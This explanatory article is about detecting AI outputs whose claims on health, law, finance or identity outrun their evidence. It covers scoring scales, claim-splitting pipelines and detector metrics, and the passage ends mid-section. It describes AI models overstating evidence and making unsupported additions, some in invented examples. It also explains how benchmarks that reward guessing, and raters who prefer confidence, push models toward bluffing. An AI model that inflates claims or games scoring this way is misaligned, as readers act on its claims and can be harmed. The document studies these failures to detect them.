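# Detecting AI Outputs Whose Claims About Health, Law, Finance or Identity Outrun Their Evidence

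## What it means for a claim to outrun its evidence

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often writes in the same assured tone whether its evidence is a dozen large studies or a single small one. Its output outruns the evidence when it states something more strongly or broadly than the evidence supports, though the statement may still be true. Researchers call this problem overstatement, overclaiming or overgeneralisation. It is related to the better-known problem of hallucination, in which a model produces a plausible falsehood. Detecting overstatement means comparing how much a sentence asserts with how much its evidence supports.

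Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether magnesium tablets help with sleep, and it answers, "Yes. Magnesium helps people fall asleep faster. A clinical trial found that it cut the time to fall asleep by 11 minutes." In this invented example, the trial enrolled 48 adults aged 65 to 80 with insomnia. Researchers randomly assigned half to magnesium and half to a placebo for eight weeks, and nine people dropped out. Those on magnesium fell asleep 11 minutes sooner on average, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) of 1 to 21 minutes.

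The answer contains two claims, where a claim is one checkable statement taken from an AI output. The claim about the 11 minutes reports the trial accurately. Readers will act on the other claim, that magnesium helps people fall asleep faster, but it is much broader than a trial of 48 older people with insomnia can support.

Medicine has a scale that helps show how far a claim outruns its evidence. Reviewers of medical evidence mostly use GRADE, which sorts the certainty of a finding into four levels and matches each level with suitable wording. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* summarizes the wording: at high certainty a treatment "reduces" a risk, at moderate certainty it "probably" does, at low certainty it "may", and at very low certainty the effects are "very uncertain". Numbering the levels from 4 down to 1 gives a single scale for rating both the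 claim's wording and the evidence.

A randomised trial starts at the top of the scale. Here a reviewer would take off one level for imprecision, because the interval nearly touches zero, and one for risk of bias, because almost a fifth of the participants left. That leaves low certainty, or level 2. The main claim, first narrowed to the people the trial studied, then fares as follows at four strengths:

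| Wording of the claim | Strength asserted (*s*) | Strength the trial supports (*e*) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is very uncertain whether magnesium helps older adults with insomnia fall asleep faster. | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Magnesium may help older adults with insomnia fall asleep faster. | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Magnesium probably helps older adults with insomnia fall asleep faster. | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Magnesium helps older adults with insomnia fall asleep faster. | 4 | 2 | 2 |

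The wording passes the evidence between "may" and "probably". In general,

$$\text{gap} = \max(0,\; s - e),$$

where $s$ is the claim strength (how certain, general, causal or binding the wording makes the claim) and $e$ is the greatest strength that the evidence set licenses, both on one ordered scale. The evidence set is whatever material someone judges the claim against. An overstated claim is one with a gap above zero on a point that the evidence does address.

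Because of the maximum in the formula, excessive caution scores zero. The first row of the table understates the trial, but that is a different fault, which a detector of overstatement should ignore. The levels only give an order, so a gap of 2 is worse than a gap of 1 but not necessarily twice as bad.

The chatbot's original sentence has a larger gap than any row of the table because it also omits the restriction to older adults. For a claim about "people" in general, the reviewer would subtract another level for indirectness (the evidence comes from a different group than the claim is about), so $e$ falls to 1 and the gap is 3. The same evidence supports a wider claim less well, even when the claim's tone is unchanged.

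A single scale misses some of the ways a claim can outrun its evidence. *There is life beyond the statistical significance* describes the table that Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research, uses to word its conclusions. The table combines certainty with the size of the effect, so a small effect at moderate certainty becomes "probably reduces slightly". An answer that keeps "probably" but drops "slightly" overstates the effect. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) adds exclusivity, as when a model turns "a treatment" into "the only treatment". Anyone who applies the formula to real text has to score these dimensions separately or use the worst score among them.

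Outside medicine, the scale can be continuous. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran much the same exercise on a finding from a machine-learning paper. They worded the claim in four ways, held the evidence fixed, and had a trained model score each version from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). The version that began "our observations suggest" scored 0.1, two intermediate versions scored 0.2 and 0.6, and the one with "we formally prove" scored 0.85, since the paper contained plots and measurements but no proof. This is a single example from one paper, but it isolates the effect of the wording.

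### Three evidence sets

The discussion so far has used the trial as the evidence. In practice, "the evidence" could mean the passage that the answer cites, everything that the system read before answering, or everything known about the question. A claim can be supported by one of these but not by another.

Suppose the chatbot uses the careful wording, that magnesium may help older adults with insomnia fall asleep faster, and attaches a single sentence from the trial's abstract: "Time to fall asleep was 11 minutes shorter with magnesium than with placebo." That sentence alone doesn't support the claim, because it mentions neither age nor insomnia. The whole paper, which the system had read, does support it. Whether the claim fits everything known depends on what other studies found. If two larger trials agree with the small one, then $e$ rises to 3 and even "probably" becomes acceptable.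 If they found no difference, even "may help" is too strong.

The measured share of supported claims can depend greatly on which evidence is considered. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models 222 synthetic clinical questions, along with the relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Each model had to back every claim with a word-for-word quotation. A support judge (a model that decides whether given evidence supports a given claim) then saw only the question, the claim and its quotations. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. When the judge also searched the guideline sections the model had been given for support it hadn't quoted, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%.

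For GPT-5.4, the same two figures were 75.6% and 92.7%. The two models differ by 38 points when their claims are checked against quotations alone, but by fewer than 8 when they are checked against everything the models read. Most of the apparent difference therefore comes from how much each model quotes, and only a little from whether its claims had a basis. A buyer who compared only the quotation figures would wrongly conclude that one model makes things up far more often than the other.

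The study did not test the third set, which is the one that matters to a patient. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a guideline may be out of date, so a claim can be fully supported by it and still be clinically wrong. A claim may also be correct even though its quotation does not support it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a similar distinction from research on hallucination, between faithfulness errors, which involve the material or instructions that the user supplied, and factuality errors, which conflict with what can be verified about the world.

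The right set of evidence to check a claim against depends on the question. Checking against the cited passage tests whether a busy reader can verify the answer on the spot. Checking against everything the system read tests whether it went beyond its material. Checking against everything known tests whether someone can safely act on the claim, but this set takes by far the most work to assemble. It is also the only set available when a model answers from memory, without looking anything up or citing anything. A percentage of "supported claims" means little unless readers know which set was used.

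### Four kinds of failure

Zhang and colleagues sort the ways a claim can fall short into four kinds, and their definitions are precise enough to use here. The first test is whether the evidence contains anything on the point the claim makes, since a claim can overstate the evidence only if there is some on that point.

*Strength inflation* means stating a point found in the evidence with more certainty or force than the evidence supports. For example, an answer might turn a guideline that doctors "may consider" a drug into a statement that they "should" prescribe it. Dropping a hedge also counts, as when "magnesium may help" becomes "magnesium helps".

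In *scope inflation*, a claim makes the same point as its evidence but applies it to a wider group or wider conditions. The magnesium answer does this when it applies evidence from 48 older adults to "people". The term covers only cases where the evidence is explicitly limited to a narrower group or set of conditions and the claim loosens or drops that limit. If the claim substitutes a different group that the evidence doesn't cover, such as pregnant women, the failure is an addition.

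Scope inflation has the longest record outside clinical question answering. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad generalisation that summaries by people had. Most of the models still overgeneralised when prompted for accuracy. Newer models have since replaced these, so the percentages are out of date, but the pattern is a reason to test for scope separately from tone.

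*Association stated as cause* (a "causal upgrade" in the paper) presents a correlation as an effect. Suppose a survey found that people who eat more magnesium sleep longer. "Eating more magnesium lengthens sleep" would be a causal upgrade, since those people may also exercise more or drink less. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* explains that GRADE applies the same caution by typically starting randomised trials at a higher level of certainty than studies without random assignment, though some researchers have criticised this rule.

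An *unsupported addition* is a new number, mechanism, example or reason that the evidence does not mention. In one real case, Claude Opus 5 advised counselling a pregnant patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quoted evidence covered the counselling, the dose and the benefit, but not when to start. The advice was therefore an unsupported claim, meaning one with at least one part that the evidence set does not establish. Unsupported claims also include overstatements, because an overstatement contains a part that the evidence does not establish.

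In the formula, strength inflation raises $s$, while scope inflation and causal upgrades lower $e$. An addition has no value of $e$ on the scale. Setting $e$ to 0 makes the gap equal to $s$, which at least ranks a bold addition above a hedged one. But the gap doesn't show which repair is needed. An editor fixes an inflated claim by softening or narrowing it, and an addition by finding a source or deleting the words. Additions are also by far the most common of the four types in the clinical answers that Zhang and colleagues examined, and many of them no longer count as additions when the evidence includes the whole section instead of only the quotation.

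A claim can fit more than one kind, so the judge's instructions include tie-breaking rules. If a claim overstates one point and adds another, the judge reports the overstatement. If several overstatements apply, it prioritizes the causal upgrade, then scope, then strength. Reversing that order would produce different counts from the same answers.

### Overstated, false, fabricated, miscalibrated

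A claim is overstated when it is stronger than its evidence supports, even if it turns out to be true. A claim can also be false without being overstated. Suppose a chatbot writes, without qualification, that "magnesium helps older adults with insomnia fall asleep faster" based on evidence from 48 people, and two trials of 600 people each later confirm it. The statement was true all along, but the chatbot still overstated its case because the evidence it had was too weak to justify such an unqualified claim.

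The reverse case, a false claim that is well supported, is more common than one might expect. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) compiles 45,134 clinical claims, with separate labels for strength of evidence and for truth. They include 395 once-standard practices that randomised trials later overturned. Nearly all of these carry a "high" grade for their apparent standing before the reversal. The grades are rough because an automatic process assigned them, but such cases do exist. A model that confidently recommended one of these practices the year before the decisive trial would have been wrong without overstating the evidence.

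Most of the claims a detector has to catch fall between clearly false and well stated. The twelve health claims tested in *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) fall into three groups: fabricated mechanisms with no scientific support, claims that start from a real biological mechanism and exaggerate its effect or scope, and broadly defensible claims in absolutist language. A fact-checker who can answer only "true" or "false" handles the first group well but has trouble with the other two, because each of those statements is partly right.

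Fabrication, also called confabulation, is a separate problem. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes it as a model answering without enough knowledge, so that the answer may change arbitrarily when someone asks again. Inventing the magnesium trial would have been fabrication, but the trial exists, and the chatbot might describe it in the same inflated terms every time. Asking twice and comparing the answers, a common check for fabrication, can therefore miss an overstated claim.

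Calibration is a property of many statements taken together. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance. A model could be well calibrated over ten thousand answers and still overstate the one a patient reads. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* uses proxies for two kinds of confidence: how certain the words sound and how confident the model is internally as it generates them. The strength of the evidence is separate from both, so a claim's wording can match the model's internal confidence exactly even when the evidence justifies less confidence.

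### How different subjects grade support

The formula needs a value for $e$, and each field has its own habits for finding one.

Medicine has the most explicit standards for rating evidence. *Patient Education and Self‐Management in Adults With Temporomandibular Disorders* gives the definitions of the four GRADE levels of certainty. At high certainty, reviewers are very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate, and at very low certainty, they think it is likely to be substantially different. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists the reasons for changing a rating. Risk of bias, imprecision, inconsistency between studies, indirectness and publication bias (the tendency of disappointing results to stay unpublished) lower it, while a large effect, or one that grows with the dose, raises it.

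GRADE separates the certainty of evidence from the strength of a recommendation. A panel may strongly recommend something on weak evidence because waiting would do great harm. An AI answer that changes that panel's "we strongly recommend" to "studies clearly show" overstates the evidence.

Letter grades mix the two more closely. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and other preventive care, grades each service A, B, C, D or I. Tayebi Arasteh maps A to high, B to moderate, C to low, and both D and I to very low. The panel gives an I when the evidence is insufficient and a D when it is reasonably sure that a service brings no net benefit. Grouping D with I makes sense for the claim "this service helps", because neither grade supports it. But a D is good support for the claim "this service does not help", and an I supports neither claim. The level of $e$ therefore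 always depends on both the claim and the evidence set.

Lawyers grade sources by their authority. A statute, or a ruling by a state's highest court, binds the lower courts of that state. A ruling from another state may persuade a judge but cannot bind her. A remark that the court did not need for its decision carries less weight, and a law firm's blog carries less still. A ruling can also lose its authority when a later court overrules it. So "tenants may withhold rent until the landlord makes repairs" might be sound for one state, subject to conditions about notice, but scope inflation for a reader in another. Turning "a court has held" into "the law is" is the legal counterpart of turning "may" into "does".

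In finance, claims rest on filings and arithmetic. An audited annual report is stronger evidence than an unaudited quarterly statement, and both are stronger than a manager's remarks to analysts. Any calculated figure must also follow from the numbers in the filings. If a company's filings show revenue of \$200 million one year and \$230 million the next, they support "revenue grew 15%" but not "revenue grew 20%". "Revenue is growing 15% a year" infers a trend from a single interval. "Revenue will keep growing" is a forecast, which no filing can establish, though a filing can support a statement about what management expects.

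An identity claim is a statement of who a person is, what traits they have or what they have done. It is useful to distinguish what the person has stated, what a record documents and what someone has only inferred. A person's own statement is about the best evidence of their religion, while their surname is very poor evidence. For a crime, a court's record of conviction supports "convicted of", a charge sheet supports only "charged with", and a newspaper's report of a complaint supports "accused of". The evidence also has to concern the right person, and an output about someone with a common name may draw on genuine documents about someone else.

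These four subjects get special attention because people act on what they read about them. A reader may change a dose, miss a filing deadline, move savings or refuse to hire somebody. A sensitive claim is a claim about health, law, finance or a person's identity that someone could act on to their own or another's harm. The person harmed is often not the one who asked, most obviously with identity claims. Readers are also badly placed to notice when a claim outruns its evidence. Tayebi Arasteh points out that when a model discussing medicine sounds equally sure of an early result and an established one, the reader cannot tell from the wording which is which.

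Some claims are hard to place in or out of the category. A question about disability benefits touches health, law and money at once, and perhaps identity, so a rule that sends each output to one kind of expert will misclassify it. A claim about a group ("people from this town default on their loans") can harm a loan applicant without naming anyone. Sensitivity also depends on the reader. A sentence about aspirin and bleeding matters much more to a patient about to have surgery than to a student writing an essay. Serious harm can also come from outside the four subjects. Kalai, Nachum and co-authors, the researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech whose account of guessing follows, observe that a made-up capacity limit for an elevator is a worse error than a made-up expansion of an acronym. Lists of subjects are useful because they are easy to apply, but they cannot settle such cases without some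 judgement.

### Why models overstate

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace confident errors to two stages of a model's development.

During pretraining a model learns to imitate the distribution of a huge body of text. The authors compare generating a statement with an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid, and prove that a model which is bad at the second must make errors in the first:

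$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is how often the model's probabilities misclassify statements from an even mix of valid ones and random errors. The fraction is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 false dates. The last term, $\delta$, measures one kind of miscalibration, and standard pretraining pushes it towards zero. When both of these terms are small, a model that cannot tell a right birthday from a wrong one will produce wrong ones, even if its training text contained no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear there exactly once, we should expect errors on at least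 20% of birthdays.

That result applies to the raw model. Later training should teach it to abstain when it is unsure, and the second half of the argument explains why this happens less than it should. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so it should guess whenever $p$ is above zero. Of ten popular benchmarks examined, nine graded this way, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for admitting ignorance. Developers use such scores to choose methods and models, which favours models that guess. Letting a model search the web does not remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better on average than abstaining when the search doesn't settle the answer.

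Their remedy is to state a penalty in the question itself. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, guessing is worth

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. With $t$ at 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and with $t$ at 0.9 it is 9. A model that follows its interest will then answer only when it is more than 75% or 90% likely to be right.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, adds measurements. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher plain accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues then told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how the scoring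 worked. At thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. All four have since had successors.

This explanation fits some kinds of overstatement, as distinct from plain error, better than others. It fits additions closely, because only a specific detail can earn the point. The 2025 paper notes that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" where "sometime in autumn" would be honest. The explanation fits strength inflation more loosely, because the paper's formal argument has three outcomes (right, wrong, abstain) and, as the paper acknowledges, ignores degrees of uncertainty. Still, an all-or-nothing grader gives no credit for a well-placed "probably", so the test score does nothing to discourage overly strong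 wording. The argument explains little about scope, since a model that drops "in older adults" from a summary is leaving out a fact it had rather than guessing at an unknown one.

A second cause, which affects tone more directly, is that developers also train models on people's preferences between answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and the reward model, which is trained to predict their ratings, learns to score such answers higher. Training a chatbot against that reward model can then lead it to write "helps" where the evidence says "may help", even when it has every relevant fact.

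The evidence that incentives cause the problem is suggestive but incomplete. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This is what one would expect if the reward was causing the problem. However, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and co-authors name two contributors, a model's lack of knowledge and its incentive to answer anyway, and do not separate them empirically. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the 2025 paper, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They influence models more slowly and less visibly, by setting the terms on which developers compare them.

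### How to score a detector

Tests of methods for catching overstated claims often use five measures. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 claims, of which 100 overstate their evidence. It flags 150 claims, 80 of them correctly.

Recall is the share of overstated claims that the detector catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, here 80 of 150, or 53%. The false positive rate is the share of sound claims that it flags, here 70 of 900, or about 8%.

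A detector with a low false positive rate can still have very low precision when overstated claims are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims overstated their evidence, the same detector would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag about 77 others, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. A hospital or a bank can therefore learn very little about its own workload from precision measured on a test set with a high share of overstated claims.

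Most detectors give each claim a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a claim is flagged. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all possible cut-offs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen overstated claim scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Tayebi Arasteh reports an AUROC of 69.2% for flagging weakly supported clinical claims with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. The tests, published in 2026, covered 22 openly available models of up to 70 billion parameters. Such a probe would score a weakly supported claim above a better supported one about seven times in ten.

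Cohen's kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond chance. It is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. If two reviewers each pass 90% of claims, they will agree on 82% by chance, so 91% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.5. When two people independently labelled 70 of the clinical claims in the study by Zhang and colleagues, their kappa was 0.853. The support judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, reached 0.858 with one of them and 0.810 with the other. Both labellers co-wrote the paper and knew its definitions well, so reviewers new to the definitions may agree less.

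## Splitting an answer into claims and checking each against a source

A support judge needs a single claim and some evidence, but a chatbot writes paragraphs, so most detectors break the answer up first. A program selects the sentences that assert something, splits them into claims, restores any context that the split removed, tags the subject, searches for evidence on each claim and passes the claim and the evidence to the judge. Judging the whole answer at once would be simpler, but *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), which describes a system for checking answers to financial questions, points out that this can miss an unsupported figure in an otherwise well-supported narrative.

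Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make beetroot soup, and it answers: "Simmer four chopped beetroots in a litre of stock for 40 minutes, then blend. Nothing beats it on a cold day. In one small trial, beetroot juice lowered blood pressure in adults with hypertension, and it may improve stamina. A bowl a day can replace blood pressure tablets." (Both the answer and the trial are invented.)

The program drops the first sentence, which is an instruction, and the second, which is an opinion. It splits the third into a claim about blood pressure and a claim about stamina. On its own, "it may improve stamina" doesn't say what "it" is, so the program writes in "beetroot juice", and "a bowl" becomes "a bowl of beetroot soup". It tags all three remaining claims as health claims and searches for each. The best result is a report of the trial, in which 40 adults with untreated hypertension drank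 the juice or a placebo for four weeks. The judge then compares each claim with the report:

| Claim | What the trial report contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| In one small trial, beetroot juice lowered blood pressure in adults with hypertension. | The same finding | Supported |
| Beetroot juice may improve stamina. | Nothing about stamina | Not enough information |
| A bowl of beetroot soup a day can replace blood pressure tablets. | No test of soup and no comparison with tablets | Not enough information |

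Every step worked here, but the result is still unsatisfying because a hedged remark about stamina gets the same verdict as a sentence that could lead someone to stop taking their medicine. In practice, the early steps also introduce errors that the judge can't detect.

### Choosing sentences and resolving ambiguity

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a claim extractor from Microsoft Research. Claimify uses a language model to check each sentence for verifiable content, with the user's question and some neighbouring sentences as context. The model then keeps the sentence, drops it, or rewrites it to leave only the verifiable part.

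The model then looks for ambiguity. It may be unclear what a word refers to, as in "They will update the policy next year", or the grammar may allow two readings. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies made progress in both fields, or that each made progress in one. An ambiguity can be resolved if readers who had the context would probably agree on a reading. If the answer has already explained that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, readers would probably conclude that each company made progress in its own field, and the model rewrites the sentence to say so. Otherwise Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it, even if parts of it are clear.

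Claimify discarded between 2.4% of sentences (with DeepSeek-V3) and 5.4% (with Mistral Large) because it could not resolve their ambiguity. A Microsoft blog post about the system gives an example from an answer about emerging markets. One sentence reported a U.N. finding that contaminated water had made many residents of a Libyan city ill, "highlighting the need for improved water management". Claimify could not determine whether that last point came from the U.N. or the writer, so it discarded the whole sentence, including the claim about illness.

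When a sentence making a sensitive claim is partly unclear, a detector should keep the clear part and send the unclear part to a person, rather than discard the sentence. Discarding a few sentences does little harm to an average factuality score, but a dosing instruction that can be read two ways is dangerous because a patient may pick the wrong reading.

Claimify rarely distorts the claims it extracts. In a test on 396 Microsoft Copilot answers, with GPT-4o (August 2024 version) doing the extraction, the answers fully supported 99.0% of Claimify's claims, against 96.6% for SAFE, an earlier extractor. But Claimify's claims covered only 87.6% of the checkable information in the answers, so about an eighth of it would go unchecked.

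*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) deliberately excludes instructions, suggestions and any speculation without a named source when selecting claims to check. If the soup answer had ended "Have a bowl a day instead of your blood pressure tablets", these rules would have removed its most harmful sentence. They would also remove an unattributed forecast about a share price. A detector of sensitive claims needs to keep such sentences and write out the claim each one depends on. In the soup example, that claim is that the soup controls blood pressure as well as the tablets do.

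### How splitting loses a qualifier

Careless splitting can remove context that a claim needs. When Microsoft ran a simple splitting prompt on the answer containing the U.N. sentence, one of the resulting claims was that contaminated water in the city "caused many residents to fall ill", which presented the U.N.'s finding as a plain fact. Another example in the post is a sentence saying that the World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers when member countries failed to meet their obligations. If the split drops that condition, a fact-checker would probably call the claim false, although the original sentence is accurate.

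Lost qualifiers cause much more trouble in detecting overstatement than in ordinary fact-checking, because the detector has to measure those qualifiers. If the split reduces the trial sentence to "Beetroot juice lowers blood pressure", the judge will find inflated strength and scope and wrongly attribute them to the chatbot instead of the splitter. Conversely, if an answer claims that the juice works "in everyone" and the splitter drops those two words, the judge will miss the overstatement.

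Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, measured how often such errors occur. Their six-step pipeline used GPT-5.1 for splitting and restoring context, and GPT-5-mini for the later steps. Two doctors compared 469 extracted claims with their source sentences and judged 3.6% unfaithful. The two main kinds of failure were overstated certainty and missing effect sizes. For example, a source sentence about "some studies" that had noted less chemotherapy toxicity with melatonin became a claim of a broader association, and a claim about lymphoma risk lost its confidence interval of 0.93 to 7.51.

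If errors occur independently, a rate of 3.6% gives an answer with 20 claims about an even chance of containing at least one, though Jung and colleagues call such failures rare. When only a few percent of a chatbot's claims are overstated, a splitter that distorts a similar share could produce a large part of the flags.

The prompts may be partly responsible, because they require the model to leave out anything specific to a study and to remove phrases such as "the study" and "this evidence". That suits a benchmark that compares conclusions, but a detector of overstatement needs the opposite instruction, because removing "in this study" turns one result into a general statement.

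The simplest remedy is to treat attribution as part of the claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* does this with rules that keep "X reports Y" whole. The judge must then check more than whether X reported Y, or an answer could make any weak finding pass by naming its source. Claimify puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so that a reviewer can see which words were not in the original sentence.

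A program can also check whether anything was lost when the answer was split into claims. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) lists the names, dates and figures in a sentence and checks that each appears in at least one of the claims. On a set of news sentences, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 84% of these details at first, and 99.8% after a second prompt pointed out what was missing. A program can check for hedges such as "may" and "suggests" in the same way, using a list of hedging words, but it has to check each claim separately. Otherwise the "may" in the stamina claim would hide the loss of another hedge elsewhere in the sentence.

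*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) represents a claim as a core statement with any qualifiers attached. For example, "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" becomes a core statement about the population, with one qualifier for the date and another for the exclusion. The judge marks which part is wrong, and a claim with $m$ qualifiers counts as $m+1$ units, so this claim scores two thirds instead of zero if only the date is wrong.

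Partial credit is fair for rating an answer's overall accuracy, but it is unsafe for a dosing instruction that has the right drug and dose but the wrong daily maximum. A sensitive claim should therefore get the score of its worst part. Attaching qualifiers to claims also can't reveal a restriction that the chatbot left out. The answer about magnesium and sleep never mentioned older adults, so there was no qualifier to attach. To catch such scope inflation, the judge has to check the evidence for limits missing from the claim.

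A more radical remedy is to split fewer sentences. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) represents each sentence as a graph whose nodes are the things it mentions and whose links are the factual connections between them. If the graph is in one piece and no two nodes are more than three links apart, the judge checks the sentence whole. Otherwise, it checks the links one at a time with the full sentence still in view, including any negation, hedge or attribution.

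Liu and colleagues found that short claims supplied with their evidence were best checked whole, without splitting. With Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, this gave an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 87.6%, against 83.5% for their own method. With the larger Qwen3.5-397B, the difference was only 0.3 points. Long answers still need splitting, since each part needs its own evidence and a reviewer has to know which part failed. A sensible compromise is to search with the separate claims, then show the judge both the claims and the original sentence.

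### Tagging the subject of each claim

The question about beetroot soup was a cooking question, so a system that tags the question or the answer as a whole will label it as a recipe and may never check the sentence about tablets. The program therefore has to tag each claim separately, and it has to restore the claim's context first, because "it can replace them" contains no medical word.

Relevance filters can also remove such remarks. SAFE removes claims that don't bear on the user's question, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports a criticism by Song and colleagues that this step also discards many verifiable claims. A filter could well delete the sentence about tablets because it is irrelevant to making soup. It is safer to tag sensitive claims before filtering and exempt them from the filter.

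Jung and colleagues also use a relevance filter, which labels claims "Foo" or "Not Foo" instead of "relevant" or "irrelevant" so that the model follows the written definition and not the meaning it learned for "relevant". Similar labels would help with tagging, where the same problem arises with a word like "health". The tagger should apply the definition of a sensitive claim, which covers some statements about food and leaves out many about anatomy.

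Metropolitansky and Larson deliberately select claims by whether they can be verified, because they consider it subjective whether a claim is worth checking. People will indeed disagree about such judgments, for example about whether a remark on stamina is a sensitive claim. When in doubt, the tagger should tag the claim, because an unnecessary tag leads to an extra check, while a missing one can mean no check at all. A claim about disability benefits can carry several tags and should then go through every check those tags require.

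The tag determines how a claim is checked. A health claim might go to a judge that reads guidelines, as in the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues, a legal claim to a check of the cited case, and a financial claim to a program that recomputes the figure. For an identity claim, the search must first confirm that its sources are about the right person. A claim that the system can't classify should get more scrutiny, but *CLAIR-Fin* may give it less. When its splitting step fails, the system treats the whole question as one claim about causes, the type most likely to skip the later debate between models.

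### Verdicts and graded scores

Most support judges choose between three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is insufficient to decide. None of these fits an overstated claim well. A trial in older adults doesn't refute a claim about everyone, so a careful judge answers "not enough information", the same verdict it would give if the search had found nothing.

*SciLens* (2026), a system that checks scientific claims against tables and figures, uses a stricter rule:

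$$\text{Supported}(c, e) \iff e \models a \;\text{ for every central part } a \text{ of } c.$$

Here $c$ is the claim, $e$ is the evidence (in the gap formula, $e$ was its strength), and $e \models a$ means that the evidence establishes part $a$. If any central part is contradicted, missing or unclear, the verdict is "refuted". This rule catches overstated claims but gives them the same verdict as false ones. The system's treatment of qualifiers is more useful. It checks words such as "all" and "only" strictly, because one counterexample disproves a claim that uses them, and judges "usually" or "slightly" by the main trend in the data.

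Experts often disagree about whether a source supports a claim. In Jung and colleagues' study, two experts judged whether Cochrane reviews supported, contradicted or did not support claims in AI-written conclusions. They agreed on 69% of claims (kappa 0.52). GPT-5.4-mini agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other (70%, kappa 0.51). The model is an acceptable substitute for one of these experts, but a single verdict from either is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues' labellers agreed much more closely, but on a different task.

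A graded score preserves the difference that was lost in the soup example. On the four-level scale, with $e$ set to 0 where the evidence doesn't address the point, "may improve stamina" has a gap of 2 and "can replace blood pressure tablets" has a gap of 4. Someone with time to review only one claim would know to choose the second. Such scores are hard to produce reliably.

RIGOURATE, the scorer that rated one finding in four different wordings, is the most developed attempt to do so. James and colleagues built it from 872 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, whose reviewers had all given the paper the same overall score. Eight openly available models voted on which sentences in the abstracts and introductions presented the paper's own contributions, and a majority agreed on 10,641. The models then chose supporting text, figures and tables from the body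 of each paper.

Each claim was scored for overstatement from 0 to 1, first from the paper alone and then with each peer review added as context. The reviews changed the scores only a little, even though they contain experts' complaints about missing experiments and excessive generalisation. The average score rose by 0.028, with 51.0% of scores going up and 32.6% going down, and the scores with and without reviews had a correlation of 0.79.

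To check the scores, two PhD-level raters in computer science and machine learning each graded 30 sets of claims and evidence on a five-point scale. Agreement between the models and the raters was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is encouraging, but the sample is small, and another 30 sets could easily have given a higher or lower figure.

The researchers then trained smaller models to predict the scores. They measured success with the concordance correlation coefficient,

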